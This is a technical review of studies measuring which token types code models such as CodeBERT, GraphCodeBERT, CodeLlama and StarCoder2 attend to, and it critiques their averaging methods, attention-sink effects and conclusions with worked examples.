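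Separators also receive a lot of attention, so if high attention marks useful tokens, their vectors should do well too. Sharma and Fard leave separators to future work, and they don't report results for an unweighted sum of the identifier vectors or an average over all token vectors. Without these comparisons, the improvement could come from using many vectors instead of one.

### Token strings and statements in CodeBERT

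Zhang and colleagues scored individual strings, such as `public` or `filename`, instead of broad types. They averaged the attention each string received over all of CodeBERT's heads and layers and all the string's occurrences. Modifiers such as `public` and `private` ranked high, as did data types such as `Map` and `String`. The branching keywords `if` and `switch` ranked low. Among whole statements, method signatures ranked first. They took the low ranks of `if` and `switch` as a sign that CodeBERT has a weak grasp of program structure. They used the rankings to build DietCode, a method for deleting less important code from the input.

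Averaging attention over every context loses information. *LEANCODE*, a later method for shortening code, instead uses averages that take each token's context into account. Averaging over heads also loses information. In their Java model, Sharma and Fard found that heads in the middle layers differ more from one another than heads in the lower and upper layers, and a single average hides these differences.

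### Why the two studies disagree about keywords

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies label tokens. Sharma and Fard count `public` as a modifier, `if` as a keyword, and `String` and `Map` as identifiers. Their low score for keywords therefore agrees with Zhang and colleagues' low ranks for `if` and `switch`, and their low score for data types does not cover `Map` and `String`. Only the disagreement about modifiers remains unexplained.

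Most of that difference arises because Sharma and Fard's method totals attention for each category, while Zhang and colleagues' ranking uses the average per token. With `public` added in front, `readFile` has 20 tokens. If `public` received 10 percent of the attention, each of the nine identifiers 5 percent, and each of the other ten tokens 4.5 percent, Sharma and Fard's method would give identifiers 45 percent, separators 36 percent and modifiers 10 percent, so modifiers would look unimportant. Zhang and colleagues' ranking would put `public` first, with twice the score of any identifier, though both results would correctly describe the same weights.

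Function length could also explain why `public` scores higher than `switch`. A modifier can appear in a getter of 20 tokens or in a method of 200, whereas a `switch` statement rarely fits into a very short method. Each token's share of attention is larger in a short function, so `public` would rank higher even if attention were spread evenly. Zhang and colleagues describe a plain average and don't make clear whether they corrected for length or how they treated the attention on special tokens. But length can't explain the whole range of their scores, because their lowest average, about 0.00005, is far below the 0.002 that each token in a 512-token input would receive if attention were spread evenly.

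Position may also affect the ranking. `public` is usually the first word of a Java method, a return type such as `String` or `Map` comes soon after it, and the signature is the first statement unless an annotation precedes it. If the model generally attends more to the start of the code, all of these would rank higher. Zhang and colleagues could check this by comparing attention to `String` in the signature and in the body of the same functions, or attention to signatures that follow an annotation and signatures that don't.

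The models also differ in their training data. CodeBERT saw the documentation of many functions along with the code. The signature, with its descriptive name and its types, is often the part of a method closest to the English description, so it could help CodeBERT restore hidden words in the documentation. Sharma and Fard removed all comments, so the signature could not help their model in this way. Scoring both models with the same method would show how much of the difference is due to training, but nobody has done this.

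### Low attention to `if` and the grasp of branching

Zhang and colleagues' inference from `if` to program structure is weak because a token can receive a lot of attention from a few other tokens and still have a low average. Suppose a function has 100 tokens, and the five tokens of a condition each give 20 percent of their attention to the `if` in front of them, while the other 95 give it none. The average is 0.01, the same as if every token spread its attention evenly. *What Do They Capture?* (2022) shows a similar case in layer 5 of CodeBERT, where `if` and the tokens of its condition are closely connected.

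Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested the knowledge of branching more directly in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*. They kept CodeBERT frozen and trained a small classifier on its vectors to recognize relations including data dependency and control dependency, which holds when a condition decides whether a statement runs. The classifier scored more than 60 percent on both, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 100 percent is perfect. Such a classifier can learn some of the pattern by itself, but the vectors clearly contain information about branching.

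The same study counted the heads that put significantly more attention on related tokens than on unrelated ones. On Java code, 65 of CodeBERT's 144 heads did this for control dependency, 133 for data dependency and 129 for control flow, the order in which statements run. Yet across the models, the classifiers did best on control dependency, which had the fewest such heads in CodeBERT, and worst on control flow. Control flow may have so many heads because the statement that runs next is usually the next one in the text, and attention favors nearby tokens anyway.

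Zhang and colleagues may still be partly right about CodeBERT's limits. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) tested whether attention heads pick out tokens that have a given grammatical relation, and found that the heads largely do worse than a rule that always chooses the token at a fixed distance. Ma and colleagues found that control flow was the weakest of the three relations they tested. Both results concern relations between particular tokens, which the average attention on the word `if` does not measure.

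## Attention in models fine-tuned for a task

The name `readFile` is useful to a model that writes summaries because it already contains most of the summary, but a model that only restores hidden tokens has no special use for it. If attention depends on what a task requires, the same encoder should therefore produce different attention patterns after fine-tuning on different tasks. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT for summarization, translation and refinement. Attention differed between tasks, and they concluded that in most cases the models are learning what they are supposed to learn. The evidence supports the difference between tasks fairly well, but not the conclusion about learning.

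### Two encoders and three tasks

Each model had a pretrained encoder and an added six-layer decoder. The training sets ranged from 10,300 functions for translation to 251,820 for Python summarization, and training ran for 100 passes over the data. The table gives per-token scores for encoder-decoder attention on the test functions, with CodeBERT's figure first in each cell and GraphCodeBERT's second.

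| | Java summarization | Python summarization | Java-to-C# translation | Java refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method name | 39.4 / 41.0 | 46.2 / 54.2 | 21.4 / 22.8 | 22.0 / 19.4 |
| Input variable | 13.9 / 15.1 | 12.0 / 12.8 | 9.6 / 7.9 | 16.6 / 17.2 |
| Local variable | 10.0 / 8.4 | 9.8 / 7.6 | 11.4 / 11.9 | 17.9 / 18.9 |
| Method call | 10.5 / 8.4 | 16.0 / 10.8 | 24.3 / 23.5 | 20.3 / 21.2 |
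| Type identifier | 13.1 / 13.1 | none | 20.7 / 21.7 | 9.8 / 10.0 |
| Language keyword | 5.6 / 6.6 | 7.8 / 7.0 | 6.5 / 6.2 | 7.8 / 7.7 |
| Other | 7.5 / 7.3 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 6.3 / 6.1 | 5.6 / 5.7 |
| BLEU | 17.7 / 5.3 | 19.1 / 4.2 | 79.9 / 80.6 | 91.1 / 91.3 |
| Test functions | 10,955 | 14,918 | 1,000 | 6,545 |

In summarization, method names receive by far the most attention. In translation, method calls, method names and type identifiers all score between 20 and 25. In refinement, method names, method calls and both kinds of variable score nearly the same. Keywords score low in all three tasks. Based on the published counts, CodeBERT gives a method name about 4.3 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly in Java summarization, 2.2 times in translation and 2.4 times in refinement.

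The two encoders produce very similar scores on the same task, differing by at most 2.7 points in translation and refinement. The pattern therefore seems to come mostly from the task and its data rather than the choice of encoder.

Haji Mohammadkhani (2023) presents a longer version of the study in a master's thesis, *Explainable AI for Software Engineering*. According to the thesis, but not the paper, the weight of a name split into subwords is the mean of the subwords' weights, so method names can't lead because their subwords' weights were added together. This conflicts with the statement in both the paper and the thesis that the scores for each generated token add up to 1, so one of the two descriptions must be inexact.

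### Why the scores differ between tasks

Much of the pattern may depend on which tokens the decoder has to get from the input. A decoder also uses its own earlier output, so after `return content` it can predict the semicolon without the input, but it needs the input to predict which variable is returned. This would explain why keywords and "other" tokens score low in all three tasks.

This is easy to see in refinement, because the decoder mostly copies. According to the thesis, 99.97 percent of the tokens that CodeBERT generates in refinement also occur in the input. Method and variable names score between 17 and 22, while "other" tokens score only 5.6. If the decoder copied each function token by token and attended only to the token it was copying, every token would receive the same amount of attention, and all seven types would score 14.3.

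The paper interprets the refinement scores differently, suggesting that the models have learned that fewer bugs occur in type identifiers, keywords and "other" tokens. The scores can't show this because they are averages over the whole output, nearly all of which is unchanged code. To find out which tokens a model attends to when it repairs code, the researchers would have to measure attention for only the few output tokens that differ from the input.

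Haji Mohammadkhani mentions that the refinement dataset replaces all function and variable names with generic ones such as `METHOD_1`, which carry no information about what a function does. CodeBERT's method-name score could be lower in refinement than in summarization simply because the names are uninformative. Yet the method name has the highest score of the seven types for CodeBERT in refinement, which suggests that something other than its meaning raises its score, possibly its position near the start or the bias that function length introduces.

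That bias grows with the range of function lengths, so it probably affects summarization more than refinement. The Java summarization test set contains functions of 20 to 512 tokens. The refinement functions come from the "medium" part of a dataset that its creators divided by length, so their lengths should vary much less. This bias could explain some of the drop in the method-name score from 39 to 22.

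The scores for translation are easier to explain. Java and C# share most of their common keywords, but type names and library calls often differ, as with Java's `boolean` and C#'s `bool`. The high scores of type identifiers and method calls are consistent with the decoder attending to the input where the two languages differ. Method names also score high, although translation usually leaves them unchanged. Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues infer that the models use the name to understand the function, but copying could also explain the score, since the decoder has to write the name and can only get it from the input.

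All of these comparisons use different functions for each task, so any difference in attention could come from the data. A better-controlled experiment would give the summarization, translation and refinement models the same Java functions, so that only the tasks they had learned could explain the differences.

### The paper's conclusions and its own scores

Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its tables. It states that GraphCodeBERT attends more than CodeBERT to the structural parts of code, probably because its pretraining included data flow. But GraphCodeBERT has the lower structural score in three of the four comparisons:

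| Task | CodeBERT, structure | GraphCodeBERT, structure |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| Java summarization | 29.2 | 28.2 |
| Python summarization | 23.8 | 17.8 |
| Refinement | 38.0 | 38.9 |

Type identifiers always score higher in GraphCodeBERT, as the paper also points out, but only by 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 points. GraphCodeBERT is pretrained on data flow, which connects variables, so an effect of this pretraining should appear first in the variable scores. Local variables score higher in GraphCodeBERT in translation and refinement but lower in both summarization tasks, so there is no consistent effect.

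For both models, keywords score higher in refinement and Python summarization than in translation, which contradicts the paper's claim that models focus on keywords most in translation. It also weakens the idea that translation relies on structure in the sense of control flow, since keywords such as `if`, `for` and `return` express control flow.

The results' agreement with the researchers' predictions is also less impressive than it looks. They predicted that summarization would rely on names, translation on structure, and refinement on both. The researchers deserve some credit for the first two predictions, which could have failed, though the one for translation holds only if the names of called methods count as structure. For refinement, they predicted only that it would fall between the other two.

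The paper can explain almost any score for an individual token type. It says keywords score low in refinement because they rarely contain bugs. Method names should also rarely contain bugs, but they score high, which the paper explains by saying they always attract some minimum attention. If method names had scored low in translation, the researchers could have said that the model ignores them because translation leaves them unchanged. A better test would state in advance which scores would count against the claim that a model has learned its task.

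GraphCodeBERT's summarization results are the most serious problem for the paper's conclusion that the models learn what they are supposed to learn. Its BLEU was 5.3 for Java and 4.2 for Python, compared with 17.7 and 19.1 for CodeBERT, so it had largely failed to learn to summarize. The researchers used the same settings as for the other tasks and admit that this may have lowered its accuracy. Yet GraphCodeBERT puts more attention on names than CodeBERT does, with naming scores of 64.5 against 63.3 in Java and 74.6 against 68.0 in Python. Attention to names therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to summarize, so the paper's conclusion doesn't follow, at least for summarization.

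### Attention to the words the decoder repeats

The thesis, unlike the paper, also tests whether attention is related to the output. Whenever the decoder generated a token that also occurs in the input, ignoring capitalization, the test ranked the input tokens by attention and recorded the matching token's rank as a percentage, so that 1 means the match is in the top 1 percent. If attention were unrelated to the output, the average rank would be about 50.

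In the translation of `public Record clone() {return copy();}`, for example, the decoder attends most to the input's `public` when it generates `public`. When it generates `Clone`, it attends most to the input's `Record` and second most to `clone`.

| Task | Average rank in the last three layers | Matching token among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | under 2 percent (CodeBERT), under 3 percent (GraphCodeBERT) | more than 80 percent of cases |
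| Refinement | under 4 percent | almost 70 percent |
| Summarization | under 13 percent (CodeBERT), under 10 percent (GraphCodeBERT) | 20 to 30 percent |

The test gives good evidence that attention in the upper layers tracks the tokens the decoder copies. Haji Mohammadkhani concludes that attention is a suitable way to explain these models, but grants that the test does not establish causality. Some of the hits may be easy, because the thesis's illustration accepts any identical token as a match and a function contains many identical brackets. The scores by token type are averaged over all six layers, including the first layers, where the ranks are much worse.

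The same pattern appears in summarization, where GraphCodeBERT writes much worse summaries than CodeBERT, but its attention more closely follows the words that the code and summary share. A model can therefore attend to the word it is about to write and still produce a wrong summary.

The test covers only output words that also occur in the input. In summarization, these make up between 30 and 41 percent of the output, so the test can't show what the decoder attended to when generating most of a summary. The thesis also infers from these percentages that GraphCodeBERT copies less than CodeBERT. In translation, 53 percent of GraphCodeBERT's output tokens occur in the input, against 71 percent for CodeBERT. But the two models' translations are about equally close to the reference translations, and each model matches them exactly in 59 percent of cases. The amount copied could hardly differ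 so much between such similar outputs, so the difference may come from how the analysis matched tokens.

### The same token in different statements

The seven types depend little on where a token occurs. In `readFile`, `filename` is an input variable in both the signature and the call to `load`, though a model might use the two occurrences very differently. *LEANCODE* (2025) therefore groups tokens by the statement that contains them, using the 21 categories of Zhang and colleagues. It fine-tunes CodeBERT and CodeT5 on Java code for search and summarization, and takes the attention from the last layer.

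For search, they used CLS attention, because a classifier reads the final CLS vector to judge whether a description matches the code. For summarization, they used encoder-decoder attention and kept the largest weight that each input token received for any word of the summary. They then averaged the scores for each token string t within each statement category c:

$$\mu_t^c=\frac{1}{n_t^c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t^c}s_{t,i}$$

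Here s is the attention on one occurrence of the token, and n is the number of times the token occurs in statements of that category. DietCode, the earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, uses a single average over all of the token's occurrences in the training data.

| Statement containing the token | CLS attention, search | Encoder-decoder attention, summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Method signature | 1.75 | 5.91 |
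| Return | 0.20 | 4.76 |
| Logging | 0.15 | 2.89 |
| Annotation | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| Throw | 0.09 | 3.10 |
| If condition | 0.08 | 2.50 |
| For | 0.08 | 2.99 |
| Continue | 0.05 | 1.73 |
| Case | 0.04 | 1.80 |

The attention a token receives depends heavily on the kind of statement it appears in. With DietCode's single average per token, the highest statement category scores only 1.5 times as high as the lowest in CLS attention. When each token has a separate average for each category, tokens in method signatures score 44 times as high as tokens in `case` statements. For encoder-decoder attention, the ratio between the highest and lowest category rises from 1.4 to 3.8. Words with a specific meaning, such as "accumulate" and "commerce", vary the most, scoring high in signatures, calls and returned variables and low in conditions and expressions. Brackets and numbers vary the least.

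Even a statement category describes a token's context only roughly. CLS attention in signatures averages 1.75 with a reported variance of 6.70, so its standard deviation, about 2.6, is larger than the average. Some signature tokens must therefore score far above the average and many others close to zero.

In both tasks, tokens in signatures score highest and tokens in return statements score second highest. Signature tokens score more than eight times as high as return-statement tokens in search, but only about 1.2 times as high in summarization. The researchers suggest that search depends on a function's broad purpose, which the signature expresses, while a summary may include details from the body. Keeping only each token's largest weight also narrows the gap in summarization, because a token needs to matter for only one word of the summary to score high.

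Annotations, the labels such as `@Override` that Java programmers attach to methods, change the most between the two tasks. They rank fourth of the 21 categories in search and last in summarization. The paper's text does not mention this and lists `continue` and `case` as the lowest categories for both tasks.

Function length may again raise the scores of the two leading categories, signatures and return statements, since even very short functions often contain both. Because they often appear together, length can't easily explain the eightfold gap between them in search. Position might explain that gap, since the signature comes first, but it can't explain why return statements score so high in summarization, because they usually come last. Their high score in summarization is probably the best evidence in the paper that attention depends on a statement's content.

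### Whether averaged self-attention can replace the task-specific kinds

*LEANCODE* argues that the averaged self-attention DietCode relies on can't replace CLS attention or encoder-decoder attention. In pretraining, every position has to help predict hidden or replaced tokens, so tokens throughout the method body receive attention. By contrast, a search model's output depends only on the CLS vector, and a summarization model's decoder accesses the code through encoder-decoder attention.

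In a model fine-tuned for code search, averaging attention over all positions can hide a change in attention from CLS, the token whose final vector the classifier reads. In an input with 100 positions, CLS contributes one of the 100 rows in the average. If CLS doubled its weight on the method name from 0.10 to 0.20 and the other rows stayed the same, the name's average score would rise by only 0.001. In the last layer, the other 99 rows don't affect the answer, because the classifier doesn't read the vectors they produce.

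The other rows do matter in earlier layers, because they help build the vectors that CLS attends to later. A token can influence the answer by changing its neighbors' vectors in layer 3, even if CLS gives it no weight in layer 12. The paper's division, which assigns self-attention to pretraining and the other two kinds to fine-tuning, is therefore too strict. A fine-tuned model still uses self-attention in every encoder layer, and CLS attention is part of it.

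The empirical support is thin because the paper shows heatmaps for only one function, a bubble sort. The averaged self-attention is high in both the signature and the body, while CLS attention to the code concentrates on the signature. When the decoder generates the word "bubble", the whole signature receives high weights. This example illustrates the claim without showing how often it holds. Zhang and colleagues found that signatures came first in averaged self-attention too, so the rankings agree at the top. Calculating the rank correlation between the three kinds of attention over thousands of functions would show how much they differ.

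### What differences between tasks show about learning

Decoders trained for different tasks distribute their attention differently over Java code, but for a given task the distribution is nearly the same with either of the two encoders tested. The decoder starts without pretraining, so these results are weak evidence of what CodeBERT had already learned about programs.

Attention to a token also doesn't show that a model understands it. A decoder would attend to the method name whether it copied words from the name or worked out what the method does. In an example from the thesis, CodeBERT summarized a Python method called `file` as "Write a file", although the method opens a file and reads its contents. The summary's noun matches the method's name, but getting the verb right required using the call to `read` in the body.

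Other research on fine-tuning also suggests that tasks differ in what they require, although it doesn't measure attention to the input in the same way. *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (2025) used eye-tracking records of programmers to train a model, which improved its summaries. The same kind of training lowered CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares syntax and data flow, from 15.18 to 14.94 in translation and from 5.42 to 4.77 in code completion. The researchers conclude that the gaze patterns were specific to summarization. With baseline scores this low, it is hard to rule out that the method simply doesn't work well for the other two tasks.

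Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?*, fine-tuned CodeBERT on 60 different sequences of two to four tasks. Training on refinement first raised the BLEU score for translation from 70.9 to 74.2, while training on translation first lowered the score for refinement from 79.6 to 76.8. Similarity between the two tasks' attention patterns can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The amount of data is a more plausible reason, since the refinement dataset has about 122,000 examples and the translation dataset only 11,500. Chen and colleagues also point to the small translation dataset, though they add that refinement was the only one of the three other tasks that improved translation.

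No one seems to have directly replicated the seven-type comparison with other models or more languages. *LEANCODE* adds CodeT5, but it covers only Java and groups tokens by statement. *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation* (2026) reports that when newer, large code models generate code, their attention centers on delimiters and operators, which belong to the "other" type that scored so low in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. This gives reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' assumption that patterns found in CodeBERT will be much the same in other models because all of them are transformers.

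## Attention in decoder-only code models

Most large models that write code today are decoders, whose causal mask biases attention toward early tokens. A method's signature comes before its body, so this bias can be indistinguishable from a bias toward method names and parameter types.

### Why early tokens score higher

Early tokens have an advantage in receiving attention because more positions can attend to them, and the earliest of those positions divide their attention among only a few tokens. In `readFile`, 18 positions can attend to the method name, including its own, and the first of these divides its weight between only two tokens. Only the last position can attend to the closing brace, and it divides its weight among all 19 tokens.

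In the earlier baseline for `readFile`, where every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the seven token types get these scores.

| Token type | Share of attention | Per-token score, scaled to total 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Method name | 13.4% | 33.3 |
| Type identifier | 32.7% | 27.1 |
| Input variable | 10.0% | 12.5 |
| Other | 34.1% | 9.4 |
| Method call | 3.3% | 8.1 |
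| Local variable | 5.2% | 6.5 |
| Language keyword | 1.2% | 3.0 |

Method names rank highest and keywords lowest, as in the scores that Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues published for CodeBERT on Java summarization. The causal mask can't explain their result, because encoder-decoder attention lets every output token attend to the whole input. In a decoder-only model, however, the mask could produce the same ranking, so the ranking alone would not show which tokens the model has learned to attend to.

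Dividing a token's attention by the number of positions that can attend to it removes the advantage that earlier tokens get from being visible to more positions. Earlier tokens still have a second advantage, because the positions just after them split their attention among fewer tokens. Within a function, this advantage fades when the function comes late in a long input. If 1,000 other tokens precede `readFile`, attention spread evenly over all visible tokens gives the method name and the closing brace almost the same average weight from the positions that can attend to them. The tokens that open the file, such as a license comment or the imports, then have the advantage.

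*TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting decoders while they generate code. Its measure of attention, "attention mass", does not correct for the advantage early tokens have because more tokens can attend to them. It adds up the weights a token receives from all later tokens and divides by N − 1, where N is the length of the sequence, however many later tokens there are. If, in an output of 20 tokens, every later token gives the second token 5 percent of its attention and the last token gives the nineteenth 5 percent, the second token scores 18 times as high as the nineteenth. Dividing by the number of later tokens would make their scores equal.

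### Attention sinks

Decoders also put a lot of attention on tokens that contribute little information, which researchers call attention sinks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and stress that high attention alone doesn't make a token a sink. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token receives the largest weight in 98 percent of heads.

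As with SEP in BERT, the usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. The head can give most of that weight to a token with a very small value vector, which adds little to the head's output.

The first token suits this purpose because it is the only token every position can attend to. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that no other token can change the first token's vector through attention, which makes it a stable place to put surplus attention weight. In many models, the first token is also a special marker for the beginning of the text, with no meaning of its own. Su and colleagues list strong delimiters and words with little meaning as the other common sinks in decoders.

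The best evidence that softmax causes attention sinks comes from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). It replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to add up to 1, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters. With softmax, sinks appeared during pretraining, once a model had trained effectively on enough data. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax models need sinks, with evidence from tasks that depend on a trigger.

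Newer designs reduce attention sinks in different ways. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate after the attention step that can shrink a head's output toward zero, so a head can contribute almost nothing without directing its attention to a token that has little effect on the output. Models with this gate, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, had no attention sink. The Differential Transformer subtracts one set of softmax weights from another, which can make a weight negative.

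*Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) compares the Differential design with a standard decoder and with a new design, the Integral, which averages several sets of scores before applying softmax. Each model had 1.2 billion parameters. The standard model gave the most attention to special tokens and punctuation, the Differential model shifted it sharply toward other words, and the Integral model mostly fell in between. Average accuracy on eight English benchmarks was 47.2 percent for the standard model, 47.6 for the Differential and 48.9 for the Integral. How a model distributes attention over token types can therefore change drastically while its abilities change only a little. Kobyzev and colleagues did not test code, and they acknowledge this gap.

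### How a sink distorts scores by token type

An attention sink can easily determine which token type receives the most attention. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention on average and 83 percent in one layer, according to figures cited in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026).

Suppose a model gives the first position 46.7 percent of its attention in `readFile` and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. The table leaves out the causal mask to isolate the effect of this attention sink. The per-token scores are scaled to total 100, so a token type with no advantage scores 14.3.

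| First position and its treatment | Type identifier | Keyword | Other | Each remaining type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special marker, dropped before scoring | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Special marker, counted as "other" | 11.7 | 11.7 | 29.9 | 11.7 |
| No marker, so `String` comes first | 49.7 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| No marker, with `public` added in front | 6.7 | 59.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Adding one modifier at the start of the code makes keywords, rather than type identifiers, the token type that receives the most attention, even though the model treats all tokens after the first alike. Researchers should therefore exclude the first position from the scores, whether or not it holds a special token.

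If the sink is left out, the remaining weights can be rescaled before or after the heads are combined. The order matters because sinks are much stronger in some heads than in others. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. Suppose one head puts 98 percent of its attention on the sink and 2 percent on a semicolon, while another puts 20 percent on the sink and 80 percent on a method name. Rescaling each head to 100 percent before averaging gives the semicolon and the name 50 percent each. Adding up the weights first and then rescaling gives the semicolon about 2 percent and the name 98. Adding first is better because it doesn't inflate the small weights left in a head that attends almost entirely to the sink.

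Delimiter sinks are harder to remove because some of the attention on brackets and commas may be useful, so a researcher can't simply drop them all. The standard threshold for finding sinks doesn't help much with single functions either. Su and colleagues define a sink as a token that receives more than some multiple of the average total attention, and give 1,000 as an example. Each position gives out a total of 1, so the average is always 1, and no token can receive more than the number of positions. In a function shorter than 1,000 tokens, no token can exceed a threshold of 1,000.

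### Delimiters and operators in ACTOR

The most detailed recent analysis of token types in code decoders is a by-product of ACTOR, a retrieval system described in *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*. ACTOR helps a model write functions that fit an existing project. When the model reaches a "critical" token, where an error would probably ruin the rest of the function, ACTOR looks up more code from the project.

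To train a classifier that recognizes such tokens, the developers labelled a token as critical if it met at least one of three criteria. The model's top prediction differed from the real token, or its uncertainty exceeded 0.8, measured by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, or later tokens paid the token a lot of attention. They defined this last quantity as

$$a(i)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j\in T_i}A_{j,i}$$

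where A is the weight that position j gives to position i, and T contains the five later positions that give it the most. The threshold was 0.05. They chose five because a single weight could be an outlier, while an average over all later positions would hide a strong link to a few of them.

This measure avoids much of the bias toward early tokens. The generated function follows a prompt with up to about 1,000 tokens of retrieved code, so attention spread evenly would give each token a weight of roughly 0.001, far below the threshold. The first token of the prompt, which is usually the strongest sink, isn't scored because it isn't part of the generated function.

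The paper doesn't state which layers or heads the weights come from, though, and this could determine whether a token passes the threshold. A head that always attends to the previous token gives each token one weight of 1 and four weights of 0. The average is 0.2, so every token would pass. If the developers averaged over 16 heads and the other 15 gave the token no weight, its score would be 0.0125 and it would fail.

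The study applied three criteria (misprediction, uncertainty and high attention) to tokens in DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 and 13 billion). The training data came from 1,203 functions in 102 repositories. The models always received the real preceding code, so that an early mistake would not affect later predictions. Between 5.08 and 10.62 percent of the tokens were critical, depending on the model. Mispredicted tokens were often uncertain too, but neither group overlapped much with the tokens that received high attention. In CodeLlama 7B, only 0.02 percent of tokens met all three criteria.

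The breakdown by token type covers only the smallest model. Identifiers and keywords made up most of the errors. Keywords were 6.05 times as common among tokens that were mispredicted but not uncertain as in the code overall, and 7.64 times as common among those that were both mispredicted and uncertain. Some of these errors may be harmless, because the test counts it as a mistake when the model starts a statement with `if` where the original has `return`, even though the resulting function could still be correct.

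Many of the tokens that met only the attention criterion were delimiters and operators. Operators were 1.86 times as common among these tokens as in the code overall. The paper's text gives no such ratio for delimiters, which may be numerous here only because they are common in code generally.

The paper concludes that the model's attention "centers on" delimiters and operators, but the analysis only counts how many tokens pass a threshold, not what share of the attention each type receives. The result is compatible with the low per-token score of "other" tokens in CodeBERT, because a type can have a low average and still contain many tokens that a few later positions attend to strongly.

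### Confident tokens, sinks or summaries

ACTOR's developers suggest that high attention and errors overlap little because models focus on tokens they are confident about. They also call it efficient for models to avoid focusing on tokens they can't predict.

The 0.02 percent overlap doesn't establish this, because three uncommon properties would rarely coincide even if they were unrelated. If 1 percent of tokens were both mispredicted and uncertain and 2 percent received high attention, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.02 percent. The analysis should compare each overlap with the one expected by chance.

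The explanation also needs a mechanism by which the model's confidence about a token could affect later attention to it. A decoder predicts the token at position i from its vector at position i − 1. Later positions can attend to position i, but the vector there starts from the real token, whatever the model predicted. Information about the model's confidence could still reach that position, since it can attend to position i − 1, but the paper doesn't show that this happens.

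A simpler explanation is that attention and confidence both depend on token type. A closing bracket is easy to predict from the code before it, and delimiters may attract attention for reasons unrelated to confidence. High attention and high confidence would then occur together even if neither affected the other. Comparing confident and uncertain predictions within one type, such as identifiers, would show whether any link remains.

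Delimiters could attract attention because they are sinks or because they summarize the statement before them. In `String content = load(filename);`, the vector for `load` can't contain information about the argument that follows it, but the vector for the semicolon can combine information from the whole statement. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) found that attention maps poorly encode the relations between identifiers and syntax tokens, which is slight evidence against the summary explanation.

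Opening brackets may also help a model predict the matching closing bracket. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the transformer Olmo 3 with Olmo Hybrid, which replaces some attention layers with recurrent layers that carry information forward in a fixed-size state. The hybrid predicted most kinds of tokens better, including identifiers in code. But when they placed 32 to 1,024 tokens between an opening bracket or tag and its closing partner, the transformer predicted the closing one better at every distance. Attention to opening brackets may therefore be useful, but this can't explain high attention to commas or closing brackets. Reporting each kind of delimiter separately would help distinguish these explanations.

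Replacing a semicolon's value vector with that of a semicolon after a different statement would help show whether the first semicolon is a sink or a summary. The output should hardly change if it is a sink, but should change in ways that reflect the other statement if it is a summary. Deleting delimiters would not distinguish the two, because models depend on their sinks too. Kobyzev and colleagues cite evidence that dropping special tokens and punctuation from a model's stored context harms its performance.

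ACTOR's ablation results do not clearly show that highly attended tokens matter. With all three criteria, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 11.27 percent of tasks at the first attempt on one benchmark and 20.00 percent on the other. Without the attention criterion, it solved 8.51 and 14.09 percent, which is less than the 10.42 and 16.96 percent it solved with retrieval at critical tokens turned off. The classifier trained on the other two criteria must therefore have made the output worse, perhaps by triggering retrieval at the wrong places. A comparison with retrieval at random positions would show whether attention identifies useful places.

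The developers also report that highly attended tokens become more common as models grow, and suggest that this more refined focus explains why larger models write better code. Each model family has only two sizes, so the effect of attention can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changes with size.

### Other measurements on open code models

Most other recent studies of open models group results by the token the model is predicting, which doesn't show which tokens receive attention. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) recorded the attention of three StarCoder2 models on Java code. A few tokens received so much attention that the researchers had to put the weights on a logarithmic scale before another network could learn the patterns. The attention maps of many heads had vertical stripes, which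 mean that most positions attend to the same few tokens.

They then used the type of pattern in each head to predict whether the model's next output would be correct. Half of the examples were correct, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the largest model, accuracy was 55 to 60 percent when the missing token was an identifier and just over 70 percent when it was the end of a line. Attention patterns thus contain some information about errors, but very little about identifier errors, which are among the most common in ACTOR's data.

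As a control, Katzy and colleagues also gave the models random tokens instead of code. Most of the recognizable patterns disappeared, but at least one head still produced a diagonal pattern much like one found on real code. Such a head follows position, so it would produce a score for every token type even though it doesn't respond to type.

*Protocode* (2025) compares syntax categories across newer models, including Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and StarCoder, and finds that exception handling is the weakest category in several of them. But its scores measure confidence by attributing the output to parts of the code, so they can't be compared with attention weights.

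### Models whose attention outsiders can't measure

None of these methods works on a closed model whose provider returns only the generated text. Esmaeili notes that TokenScope needs token probabilities and attention weights, which rules out many commercial services. Outside researchers have to study open models and assume that closed ones behave similarly, though a difference in architecture or even in the first token of the prompt could change the scores.

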